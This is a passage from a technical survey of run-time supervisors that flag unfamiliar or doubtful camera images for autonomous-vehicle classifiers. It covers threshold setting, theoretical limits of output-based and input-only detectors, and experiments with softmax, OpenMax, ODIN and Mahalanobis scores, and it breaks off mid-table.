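The log needs only a final class label or list of objects, not probabilities, and the vehicle's planner has to receive that output anyway. A carmaker with a sealed perception unit can therefore usually record its answers even if the supplier withholds everything else. True classes may be harder to obtain, since somebody has to label the recordings. A simulator avoids this work. Pro-SiVIC supplies the correct class of every pixel, so the VAE test lacked only a perception network to compare with those classes. CBPL was not applicable because of the scenario the researchers chose, and another team could measure risk for the same VAE.

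If the classifier's outputs are unavailable even during testing, the risk can't be measured. This could happen to a company building a supervisor for a network that another company has not yet released. A published error rate would help a little, because it would put bounds on the risk. Suppose the network misclassifies 2% of inliers and the supervisor accepts 95% of all inliers. If the supervisor accepts every misclassified image, the risk on inliers is 0.02/0.95, or about 2.1%. If it rejects them all, the risk is zero. The company could show that rejecting a few inliers raises the risk only slightly at worst, but not that it lowers the risk.

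The softmax output does not show at run time whether an answer is correct either, because a value of 0.95 for "car" comes without the true class. Geifman and El-Yaniv use softmax values only to rank answers from less to more trustworthy. An ideal ranking would place every wrong answer below every right one, which they say nobody can expect to have. An output-based supervisor therefore also gets its risk figure from labelled test images. Its advantage is that any team able to run it already has the classifier's outputs and needs only the true classes. For either kind of supervisor, labelled images give an error rate, whereas simulated driving tests can give a crash count.

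### Setting a threshold from a permitted false-alarm rate

Setting a threshold from a false-alarm rate requires only inlier scores. With 788 inlier images and a permitted rate of 5%, the supervisor may reject 39 of them, so the threshold goes between the 39th and 40th highest scores. This works for both kinds of supervisor, although an output-based one needs the classifier to produce its scores.

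A false-alarm rate of 5% is common in research but would be far too high on the road. At 10 frames per second, the supervisor would reject 1,800 ordinary frames an hour. To limit false alarms to one an hour, it could reject only one ordinary frame in 36,000, and 788 images are far too few to show whether a threshold achieves that.

SelfOracle, the image-only supervisor for steering networks by Stocco and colleagues, addresses both problems. It fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a long tail, to the scores and estimates the threshold from the curve. Developers can then set a threshold above the highest score in the sample, if the curve describes rare scores well. During driving, SelfOracle also filters the sequence of scores so that one odd frame does not trigger the safe response. A false-alarm rate measured on single images does not apply to the filtered scores, so developers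 have to measure it again on recorded drives.

### Setting a threshold from a permitted risk

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes between maximizing coverage under a fixed risk limit and minimizing risk under a fixed minimum coverage. Once the supervisor exists, a developer who fixes the coverage can set the threshold from the supervisor's scores alone, but needs the classifier's answers to measure the resulting risk. A developer who fixes the risk limit needs those answers to set the threshold as well.

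Geifman and El-Yaniv give an algorithm for the permitted-risk case. It sorts labelled test images by score, tries a threshold in the middle, and counts the $k$ errors among the $m$ accepted images. Because a small sample may look good by luck, it then calculates an upper bound $b$ on the true risk by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\, b^{j}(1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. If $b$ is below the permitted risk, the algorithm tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. It divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds it will try.

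In the eight-image example, classifier 1 makes no errors on the five images accepted at 0.55. With a $\delta$ of 0.001, and without dividing it, the bound on its risk is still 75%. A bound of 1% would require 688 accepted images with no errors. With about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for tuning and a permitted risk of 2%, Geifman and El-Yaniv's softmax threshold accepted 84.7% of a separate test set, with an error rate of 1.5% on the accepted images.

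The algorithm does not depend on where the score comes from. An input-only anomaly score with its sign reversed would work, as long as the test bench has logged the classifier's answers. But the guarantee covers only the risk, and a score that ranks errors badly may leave little or no coverage. For a permitted risk of 10%, classifier 1 can use the threshold of 0.55, while no threshold meets the limit for classifier 2. Retraining the classifier also invalidates the threshold, even if the input-only scores stay the same.

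In his 2023 thesis, Henriksson applies a permitted risk to segmentation, where risk is one minus the intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area where the prediction and the true label agree, divided by the area that either one covers. On the training images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, reducing the risk to 0.05 left a coverage of 0.62, which would satisfy a requirement of 95% IoU and 50% coverage. No threshold could meet a requirement of 98% IoU, so the developer would have to train the network further, narrow its operating conditions or revise the requirement. Results on new images would probably be worse.

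Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee also assumes that the vehicle will see images from the same distribution as the tuning images, an assumption that fails in unexpected fog. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much this matters. They tuned thresholds for 24 supervisors against nine threats, including unknown classes, blur and adversarial attacks (images altered to mislead a network). The tuning data recorded each image's score and whether the classifier's answer was correct. Thresholds did best when the tuning set contained inliers and examples of the threat they were then tested on, and the researchers conclude that developers cannot expect comparable results without this prior knowledge. Adding examples of the eight other threats didn't solve the problem.

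For unforeseen threats, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on inliers alone and choosing the threshold with the highest g-mean, which is the square root of the product of the share of wrong answers rejected and the share of right answers accepted. All 24 supervisors use the network's features or outputs, but the calculation works for any score. In the eight-image example without its outliers, classifier 1 reaches the maximum g-mean of 1 at a threshold of 0.55. For classifier 2, the g-mean is zero at every threshold, because the supervisor cannot reject A without rejecting all the right answers. If the developer of an input-only supervisor cannot see the classifier's answers on the test bench, they cannot calculate a g-mean, because they do not know which inliers the classifier gets wrong. They can still set the threshold from a permitted false-alarm rate.

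## What theory says each supervisor can infer

A network computes its softmax output from the camera image and nothing else. The output therefore holds no information about the scene, or about a possible error, that the image lacks. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Let $E$ be 1 if the classifier's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, $x$ the image and $p$ the softmax output. Then

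$$I(E;p) \le I(E;x)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Taken alone, the inequality seems to favour the input-only supervisor.

But it describes an ideal supervisor that uses everything in $x$ that bears on $E$. Because $E$ depends on the label that this particular network gives, a supervisor could do that only if it contained the network's function. An input-only supervisor usually doesn't, which is why the same anomaly scores could rank one classifier's errors well and another's badly in the eight-image example. An engineer could build a copy of the network into the supervisor, but the supervisor would then use class scores and effectively be output-based.

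The output-based supervisor receives the network's result but little information about the image. A colour frame of 752 by 480 pixels contains 1,082,880 numbers, while a softmax output for three classes contains only three, any two of which determine the third. Many different images therefore produce the same output at any practical precision. If a sunny frame and a foggy one both give 0.858, 0.116 and 0.026, a supervisor that receives only those numbers cannot accept the first and reject the second. So neither type of supervisor is better in every case.

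### What softmax removes

As in the fog example, softmax removes the overall level of the raw scores. With two classes, the scores (3, 0) and (103, 100) give the first class the same probability:

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{0}} = \frac{e^{103}}{e^{103}+e^{100}} = 0.953$$

If raw scores on the training images stay below 10, a score of 103 strongly suggests that something is unusual, but the softmax output doesn't preserve this information. A supervisor that reads the raw scores can still use it, through either the largest raw score (here 3 or 103) or the energy score, which is based on the logarithm of the summed exponentials (here 3.05 or 103.05). A supervisor can compute neither if the perception unit reports only probabilities.

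### Confidence far from the training data

Softmax probabilities change when the raw scores grow in proportion. Tripling the scores from (3, 0) to (9, 0) raises the first probability from 0.953 to 0.9999. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that moving far enough from the training data has this effect in a large family of networks.

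These networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Together with linear layers, it divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within one region, the class scores follow a fixed formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$, where $V$ is a matrix with one row per class and $a$ is a list of constants. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. Since the number of regions is finite, $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. From that point on, the lead of class $i$ over class $j$ is

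$$f_i(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_i - v_j)\cdot x + (a_i - a_j)$$

where $v_i$ is row $i$ of $V$. The first term grows with $\alpha$ and the second stays constant, so the leading class pulls away from the others and its softmax output approaches 1.

The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU and leaky ReLU activations, and max or average pooling. It requires that no region's $V$ has two identical rows, because the scores of two classes could otherwise keep changing at the same rate. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak. The theorem applies to almost every direction.

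For driving, the theorem's most important condition is that inputs can grow without limit. Multiplying an image by $\alpha$ brightens it, but a pixel at half its maximum value can only double before it saturates. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. Fog also pulls pixel values towards grey instead of scaling them up, so the theorem does not prove that fog makes a network confident. It does rule out the general assumption that a ReLU network must become less confident as inputs get stranger.

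Networks can also be highly confident on strange inputs that are ordinary bounded images. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. About 4,000 of the pictures received a top probability between 0.95 and 1.

A common remedy, also used in ODIN, is to divide the raw scores by a constant called the temperature before applying softmax. With a temperature of 3, the scores (9, 0) give 0.953 again, but (27, 0) give 0.9999, so the output still approaches 1, only at larger scores.

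In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each class score is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every score approaches zero and the softmax output approaches equal probabilities for all classes, so softmax alone does not cause high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also proved this result for RBF networks, and described a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem. For images, they propose training the network to give equal probabilities on noise, but a carmaker cannot retrain a sealed perception unit this way.

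### What a density score depends on

An input-only supervisor avoids these problems because it doesn't use class scores. Many such supervisors instead use probability density, on the assumption that unusual images have low density under a model of the training images. A VAE is one example when developers use its bound on the log likelihood as the anomaly score. Researchers have measured failures of this approach with trained models, and Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that it can fail even if the model is exactly right.

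Suppose the input is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, with density $2x$. Values near 0 are the rarest. The density is 0.2 at $x = 0.1$ and 1.8 at $x = 0.9$. Now store $z = x^2$ instead of $x$. This loses no information, since $x = \sqrt{z}$, but the density becomes

$$p_z = \frac{p_x(x)}{|dz/dx|} = \frac{2x}{2x} = 1$$

Every value now has the same density, and the ranking of anomalies has disappeared.

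Squaring works here because $x^2$ is the cumulative distribution function of $x$, the probability of drawing a value no larger than $x$. Applying the cumulative distribution function makes any one-dimensional variable with a positive density uniform, and a related construction works in many dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that a suitable re-encoding can give each point almost any chosen density, and so can reverse the ranking. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can swap the densities of one inlier and one outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests, which reject inputs whose log density is unusually high or low, are vulnerable to the same constructions.

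Camera engineers choose an encoding whenever they tune a sensor's colour response or process an image for high dynamic range. If a carmaker changes the camera's tone curve and retrains a perfect density model, different frames may count as rare, even though each frame shows the same scene as before.

Density can also mislead without any re-encoding. Le Lan and Dinh generated an image in which nearly all pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the black pixels are spread over a thousand times as many colour values as the white ones, so the two groups have the same density, and a density score flags only the dark grey pixels.

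The re-encoding argument rests on the disputable principle that an anomaly should remain an anomaly however it is encoded. Engineers do not choose image formats at random, and an ordinary format may suit density scores better than one chosen to defeat them. Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely design inputs to defeat these methods, but object that users assume the format is suitable without saying so or checking. Le Lan and Dinh also assume that the training distribution gives some density to every possible input. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead assume that inliers and outliers do not overlap, and attribute the observed failures to errors in the estimated density.

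A ratio of two densities does not depend on the encoding. For example, if the input's density is $2x$ and the background is uniform in $x$ with density 1, their ratio is $2x$. After squaring $x$, the input's density is 1 and the background's is $1/(2x)$, so the ratio is still $2x$. However, a developer must specify the background, meaning the distribution of outliers, in advance. Using a plain density score implicitly assumes a uniform background, since the score equals the ratio of the input's density to a uniform one. For pixels, a uniform background is random noise, which is a poor model of fog or city streets.

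### When a supervisor can learn to reject outliers

Both kinds of supervisor usually learn from inliers and must then reject outliers that were absent from training. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible for a family of situations, each with its own inlier and outlier distributions. Detection is learnable for a family if some algorithm, given only inliers, approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows, with one guaranteed rate for the whole family. With only one known class, this is novelty detection, the task of an input-only supervisor. The theory also applies to an output-based supervisor, because its score is still a function of the image.

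The first obstacle is that inliers and outliers can overlap. Suppose the outliers are foggy frames, and thin haze makes a tenth of the inliers indistinguishable from a tenth of the outliers. If 90% of the frames on the road are outliers, a supervisor that accepts hazy frames is wrong on 9% of all frames, and one that rejects them is wrong on 1%. If 10% are outliers, the two error rates swap. The training images are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can make the right choice in both.

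Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, show that using AUROC does not avoid the problem, even though AUROC does not depend on the share of outliers. If two kinds of outlier overlap with different parts of the inliers, the best ranking against one kind may not be the best against the other, and nothing in the training images indicates which kind the vehicle will meet.

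Removing the overlap isn't enough either. In ordinary classification, a limit on a model's flexibility (a finite VC dimension) normally guarantees that it can learn. Fang and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails for outlier detection when there are infinitely many possible inputs. With fully connected networks and no overlap, detection is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible 8-bit colour frames of 752 by 480 pixels has about 2.6 million digits, so the result is of little practical help to a developer.

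Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable for images when inliers and outliers clearly differ in both content and style. Highway photographs and handwritten digits probably meet this condition, while photographs of clear and slightly hazy highways do not. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere and that different scenarios need different ones.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find more cases in which detection is learnable. They let the required number of training examples depend on the distribution. Even then, a lack of overlap between inliers and outliers is not enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection is learnable if every outlier lies more than some known distance $\tau$ from every inlier. A supervisor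 can then accept an input if it is within $\tau$ of a training example and reject it otherwise. It never accepts an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the inlier region. If that region has a limited size, as it does for images, one sample size suffices for every distribution in the family. Assuming smooth densities instead of a known distance also makes detection learnable.

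Such a $\tau$ is hard to find for a driving camera. Two sunny frames taken a second apart can differ in more pixels than the same frame with and without a distant pedestrian. A $\tau$ large enough to connect the sunny frames could therefore also admit a frame with an unfamiliar road user. Covering a million-dimensional space would also take impossibly many training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. If so, a good benchmark result is evidence about other data only if those data share the properties.

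### Doubt about the label and doubt about the image

The learnability theorems apply to any detector. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that building detectors on classifiers, in particular, is misconceived. A classifier is trained to separate its known classes from each other, so it need not learn what separates all of them from everything else. A network trained only on trucks and cars may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares some feature with trucks, even though dogs look very different from both.

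Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty (doubt about which known label is correct) from OOD uncertainty (doubt about whether the image comes from the training conditions). Class probabilities express label uncertainty, which can be high for inliers and low for outliers. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, show several objects and so have several correct labels. Networks trained on ImageNet are uncertain about these photographs even though they are inliers, and output-based scores separated them from outliers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Many outliers also receive confident labels. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of the inliers also accepted more than 60% of the outliers on average. That average includes the largest raw score and the energy score, which both keep the magnitude that softmax removes, so restoring that magnitude does not solve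 the problem.

Supervisors that read the last hidden layer have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and used dogs as outliers. The network's hidden values for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a score based on distance from the training values had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. They also trained a linear classifier on hidden values from both inliers and outliers, an advantage no real supervisor would have. Even with a very large network, this classifier's error was over 5%. They call this error irreducible, but strictly it is a limit for linear classifiers, and a more flexible one might do better.

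Several replies are available, and Li and colleagues address some of them:

- **Ensembles.** Several networks trained on the same data may disagree about unfamiliar images. But this disagreement reflects a shortage of training data. With unlimited inlier data it would vanish, while outliers would still exist.
- **Training on some outliers.** Teaching a network to be uncertain on a set of outliers improved detection in most tests with unfamiliar classes. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions. In driving, that could mean a network that is worse at finding cars in fog.
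- **An extra class for "anything else".** Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice. They mention autonomous driving as a case where each outlier may be different from the last.
- **Earlier layers.** The hidden-layer tests used values from near the end of the network, which the early-layer supervisor of Abdelzad and colleagues avoids. They needed a set of outliers to choose the layer, but for a network trained on CIFAR-10, four different outlier sets led to the same choice. This reply has some force where a developer can read the early layers.

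The criticism also applies to input-only density models. Li and colleagues give an example with inliers drawn from a normal distribution around 0 and outliers from one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the inliers rejects values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, rejects only the highest values and approaches an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible result. The wrong model does better because the outliers happen to lie mostly above the inliers, which cannot be inferred from the inliers alone. Ranking by the ratio of outlier density to inlier density would also give 0.92.

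One can also accept the argument but make the goal to catch wrong labels rather than unfamiliar images. A wrong label harms planning whether or not the image is familiar, and label uncertainty bears directly on wrong labels. The supervisor should then report high uncertainty on ordinary but confusing images, which Li and colleagues count as a failure. They also say that many applications would benefit more from a network that keeps working under mild changes than from one that flags them.

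### Novelty, ambiguity and error

Much of this dispute comes from treating three conditions as one. An image is novel if it is unlike the training data. It is ambiguous if more than one known label fits it. The network makes an error if its answer is wrong.

| Condition | Driving example | Input-only supervisor | Output-based supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A rider on a recumbent bike, a type of vehicle missing from the training images | Can register it if it makes the frame unusual enough | Registers it only if the class scores happen to react |
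| Ambiguity | A distant vehicle on a sunny highway that could be a car or a small truck | Cannot register it if the frame is otherwise ordinary | Can register it as two similar probabilities |
| Error | A clearly visible car on a sunny highway that the network labels "truck" with a probability of 0.97 | Cannot register it | Cannot register it |

An input can be both novel and misclassified. Abdelzad and colleagues warn, for example, that a vehicle classifier may label the rider of a recumbent bike as a car. An input-only supervisor could prevent harm in that case without any information about the label, whereas an output-based one could do so only if the network were also unsure.

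Neither supervisor can observe an error directly while the vehicle drives, because the true class is unknown. Cheng and colleagues list signs from which a monitor can infer an error, such as a disagreement between sensors, a violation of physical laws, an object that vanishes from one frame to the next, or unusual activity inside the network. Novelty and ambiguity are also signs, but a confident error on a familiar image shows neither.

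In *SafetyCage*, Johnsen and Remonato tried to use a network's internal activity to detect its errors on familiar images. For each class, their method records the hidden values of training images that the network labelled correctly, and flags a new image if its values lie far from them. On handwritten digits, with a 98% accurate network, it caught 117 of 196 errors and wrongly flagged 526 correct answers (5.4%). On CIFAR-10, they deliberately used a poor network with 49% accuracy, and the method did no better than random guessing because the hidden values for right and wrong answers overlapped. The method therefore needs both a good classifier and access to its hidden layers.

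## Experiments with supervisors that read classifier outputs

In theory, an output-based supervisor can detect when a classifier is uncertain about a label, but not when it is confident and wrong. How much this limitation matters in practice depends on the network, the score and the outliers, and experiments since 2015 have varied all three. Most of them use one of four methods: a softmax threshold, OpenMax, ODIN or the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance.

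The networks in these experiments are designs from the 2010s, so the scores do not predict how a network built today would do. However, Li and colleagues' 2025 tests on ImageNet networks suggest that the basic difficulty remains, since output-based thresholds accepted more than 60% of outliers on average.

### The softmax threshold

The simplest method comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). The anomaly score is one minus the largest softmax output:

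$$A(x) = 1 - \max_i p_i$$

The supervisor needs only the largest class probability, which it subtracts from 1 to get a score. An image with outputs of 0.858, 0.116 and 0.026 scores 0.142, and one with outputs of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 scores 0.60. The only setting is the threshold. At 0.3, the supervisor accepts the first image and rejects the second.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used this score to find both wrong answers on ordinary test images and outliers. They also warned that the score is misleading as a direct measure of confidence, because networks give wrong answers high probabilities on average. It can still help detect errors if right answers get even higher probabilities. For example, if right answers cluster around 0.99 and wrong ones around 0.90, a threshold at 0.95 separates them well, even though 0.90 badly overstates the chance that an answer with that score is right.

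Cheng and colleagues describe a related score, the entropy of the classifier's full list of outputs, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. If the largest output is 0.858, entropy is 0.48 when the others are 0.116 and 0.026, and 0.51 when the other two are equal.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015) argue in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that a softmax threshold rejects uncertain answers, which is different from rejecting unknown classes. They found that only a small fraction of images from unknown classes get low probabilities for every class.

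OpenMax, their alternative, relies on the pattern of all the raw scores. A photograph of a hammerhead shark usually raises the scores for other sharks and for whales as well, but not the score for baseballs. An image with a high hammerhead score and none of the usual accompanying scores is suspicious. The method has two steps before deployment and three for each new image:

1. For each class $j$, collect the raw scores of the training images that the network labels correctly, and average them to get a mean vector $\mu_j$.
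2. Measure how far each of those images lies from $\mu_j$, and fit a Weibull distribution (a curve suited to extreme values) to the largest distances.
3. For a new image, take the few classes with the highest raw scores. Use each class's curve to compute a weight $\omega_j$, which is near 1 if the image lies close to $\mu_j$ and near 0 if it lies far away. All other classes keep a weight of 1.
4. Reduce the raw scores $v_j$ by these weights, and give what they lose to a new "unknown" class.
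5. Apply softmax to the enlarged list. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first or if the largest probability is too low.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, write the fourth step as

$$\hat v_j = \omega_j v_j \qquad\qquad \hat v_0 = \sum_j (1-\omega_j)\, v_j$$

where $\hat v_0$ is the score of the unknown class. Take an image with raw scores of 4.0 for car, 2.0 for truck and 0.5 for pedestrian, and suppose it lies far from the usual pattern for cars, so that the weight for car is 0.3. The car score drops to 1.2 and the unknown class gets 2.8. Softmax then gives 0.57 to unknown, 0.26 to truck, 0.12 to car and 0.06 to pedestrian, and the supervisor rejects an image that the plain network would have called a car with a probability of 0.858.

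OpenMax has trouble with unknown classes that resemble known ones, so Bendale and Boult also keep a threshold on uncertainty. They give the example of an unfamiliar shark, whose scores may look much like those of a familiar shark. An unfamiliar type of lorry could cause the same problem on the road.

Bendale and Boult say the scores come from the "penultimate layer", but *MetaMax* (2022) clarifies that this is the layer immediately before softmax. The method therefore needs the raw class scores but nothing deeper in the network, and it cannot work with a unit that reports only probabilities. The developer also needs either the raw scores for the training images or the finished means and curves from the supplier.

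### ODIN

ODIN changes both the softmax function and the image. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first divide the raw scores $z_i$ by a temperature $T$:

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

They then move every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the largest output, and run the network again on the altered image $\tilde x$:

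$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x \log \max_i S_i(x;T)\big)$$

The supervisor accepts the original image if the largest output for $\tilde x$ is above a threshold. The step helps because it tends to raise the output more for inliers than for outliers.

Temperature does more than flatten the probabilities. With $N$ classes and a large $T$, the largest output is approximately

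$$\frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average raw score. The ranking of images then depends on how far the top score lies above the average. Compare raw scores of (8, 7, 0) with (5, 2, 2). Ordinary softmax gives top probabilities of 0.731 and 0.909, so the first image looks more doubtful. At a temperature of 1,000, the values are 0.3343 and 0.3340, and the order has reversed. If the classes are car, truck and pedestrian, the first image shows something that is clearly a vehicle, though it is unclear which kind. A high temperature therefore makes this supervisor more tolerant of doubt about the label. That may help it find outliers, but it could make it worse at finding ambiguous images.

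*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that ODIN is insensitive to the exact temperature once it is large enough for this approximation to hold, and that temperature generally improves separation more than changing the image does. A developer without access to gradients can still use temperature scaling, because it needs only the classifier's output probabilities. The logarithm of each probability can replace the raw score, since the two differ by the same constant for every class and softmax ignores a common constant. However, the unit must report small probabilities precisely, because if it rounds 0.0004 to zero, the logarithm is undefined.

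Liang and colleagues tested a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs as outliers, and set each threshold to accept 95% of inliers. The softmax threshold accepted 34.7% of the outliers, and ODIN accepted 4.3%. The gain was smaller on harder tests. ODIN reduced the share of accepted outliers from 79.2% to 55.9% for a Wide ResNet trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with resized Tiny ImageNet photographs as outliers. Detection also tended to get worse as the outliers became statistically more similar to the training images. This is a concern for driving cameras, because their outliers may be images of the same roads in slightly worse weather.

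Liang and colleagues tuned the temperature and the step size on 1,000 images held out from each outlier set, then tested on the rest of that set. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) objects that this gives the method a different step size for every outlier set in the benchmark, and proposes choosing the step size without any outliers. Liang and colleagues had already written that the choice of tuning outliers appears to be unimportant. Even so, the 4.3% comes from a supervisor tuned on images from the same outlier set used to test it.

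### The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance

A Mahalanobis supervisor measures how far an image's values in some layer lie from the values typical of each class. Lee and colleagues introduced this use of it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). For each class $c$, the developer computes the mean $\mu_c$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ of the training images' values. For a new image with values $h$, the distance is

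$$d_c(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma_c^{-1}\, (h-\mu_c)}$$

and the anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class.

The covariance matrix records which values normally rise and fall together. Suppose two values each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both two standard deviations from the mean on each value, so checking each value alone cannot distinguish them. The Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the first point and 8.9 for the second, which is larger because the two values have moved in opposite directions.

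The covariance matrix for a layer with 512 values has 131,328 separate entries, so estimating it takes a lot of data. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) describes a common remedy, which is to keep a separate mean for each class but share one matrix among them.

The original algorithm calculates a distance in every layer, adjusts the image with a gradient step much as ODIN does, and combines the layers with weights from a logistic regression. Later versions use only one layer, which may be the raw scores or even the softmax output. Softmax outputs add up to one, so their covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse, and the developer has to drop one class or use a pseudo-inverse.

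Cheng and colleagues also question the assumption that the values follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. For a single Gaussian value, about 99.7% of inliers lie within three standard deviations of the mean, but Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 88.9% for an arbitrary distribution. If the values are not Gaussian, a threshold meant to reject 0.3% of ordinary images could reject up to 11%, which is another reason to set the threshold from measured scores.

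| Method | What it reads at run time | What developers need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | The largest class probability | A threshold |
| OpenMax | All raw class scores | Raw scores of correctly labelled training images, two settings and a threshold |
| ODIN | Class probabilities and gradients, plus a second run on an altered image | A temperature, a step size and a threshold, originally tuned on outliers |
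| Mahalanobis distance | The values of the chosen layer, plus gradients in the original version | Those values for training images of each class, and outliers for the original version |

### VGG16 against Tiny ImageNet

The 2019 evaluation study by Henriksson and colleagues tested the softmax threshold on VGG16, a network with 16 layers in series. The inliers were the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which the network classified with 91.9% accuracy. The outliers were 10,000 Tiny ImageNet photographs reduced to the same size.

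The AUROC was 0.857, so a random outlier scored higher than a random inlier about six times in seven. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the supervisor caught only 28.4% of the outliers. At the threshold where it caught 95% of them, precision was 0.623, so it rejected about 15,250 images, of which 9,500 were outliers and more than 5,700 were inliers.

CBPL, the coverage at which accuracy on the accepted images returns to its original level, was 0.2264, so the supervisor accepted 4,528 of the 20,000 images. To reach 91.9% accuracy, those images must include about 4,161 correct classifications, all of them on inliers. The supervisor therefore accepted between about 4,161 and 4,528 of the 10,000 inliers, and rejected 55% to 58% of them. A vehicle with this supervisor would have to fall back on more than half of its ordinary frames to regain the accuracy it had before the outliers appeared.

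CBFAD was zero. On the risk-coverage curve, risk fell steadily as the supervisor rejected more images, but it did not reach zero even among the images with the lowest anomaly scores, where the network was most confident. Henriksson and colleagues conclude that the largest softmax output does not reflect the true likelihood of a correct answer, and that a softmax threshold may not be the best supervisor for this network.

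The choice of outliers may account for some of this. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, including animals and vehicles that also appear in CIFAR-10. If the network correctly and confidently labels a Tiny ImageNet truck, the study still counts the answer as an error. The 0.857 is therefore probably a pessimistic estimate for outliers that really are unfamiliar. Inspecting the outliers with scores below 0.4, as the authors suggest, would help show how pessimistic it is.

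### Longer training and higher accuracy

Experiments must cover more than one trained network to show how much the results depend on the network. In work first presented at a conference in 2019, Henriksson and colleagues trained VGG16 and a DenseNet three times each, for 300 passes (epochs) through CIFAR-10. The first run was plain, the second added randomly altered copies of the images, and the third also changed the learning rate during training. Every ten epochs, they saved the network and tested the softmax threshold and OpenMax against Tiny ImageNet.

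More accurate networks generally had better supervisors, and the relationship was nearly linear. Over the three DenseNet runs, accuracy rose from 89.8% to 93.1% to 94.6%, and the softmax threshold's AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.848 to 0.875. This supports the idea that training that helps a network generalise also helps its supervisor.

VGG16 shows that the relationship is unreliable. Between the second and third runs, its accuracy rose from 91.2% to 92.0%, while the softmax threshold's AUROC fell from 0.845 to 0.814. FNR95, the share of outliers still accepted when the supervisor rejects 95% of inliers, rose from 0.15% to 1.05%, or from 15 outliers to 105. (These values stand under the heading for P95 in the results table, but the two headings appear to be swapped, since a precision of 0.0015 at 95% recall is impossible with equal numbers of inliers and outliers.)

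Henriksson and colleagues found the same rise in missed outliers among the most accurate checkpoints of both networks. They attribute it partly to overfitting, in which a network fits its training images so closely that it becomes overconfident on others, and partly to the classes that the two image collections share. They also argue that FNR95 would probably matter more than AUROC in a safety-critical application. A developer who kept the most accurate checkpoint could therefore get a worse safety cage than an earlier checkpoint would have given.

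### Three supervisors on four networks

Henriksson and colleagues then extended the experiment to four networks: VGG16, DenseNet-121 and two Wide ResNets, WRN-28 and WRN-40. They trained each on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and saved it every ten epochs, along with its best version, which gave 84 trained networks. They added ODIN as a third supervisor and used three outlier sets: Tiny ImageNet, SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs) and random noise.

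Each cell below gives the AUROC, in percent, of the softmax threshold, OpenMax and ODIN, in that order, on the most accurate version of each network.

| Network | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
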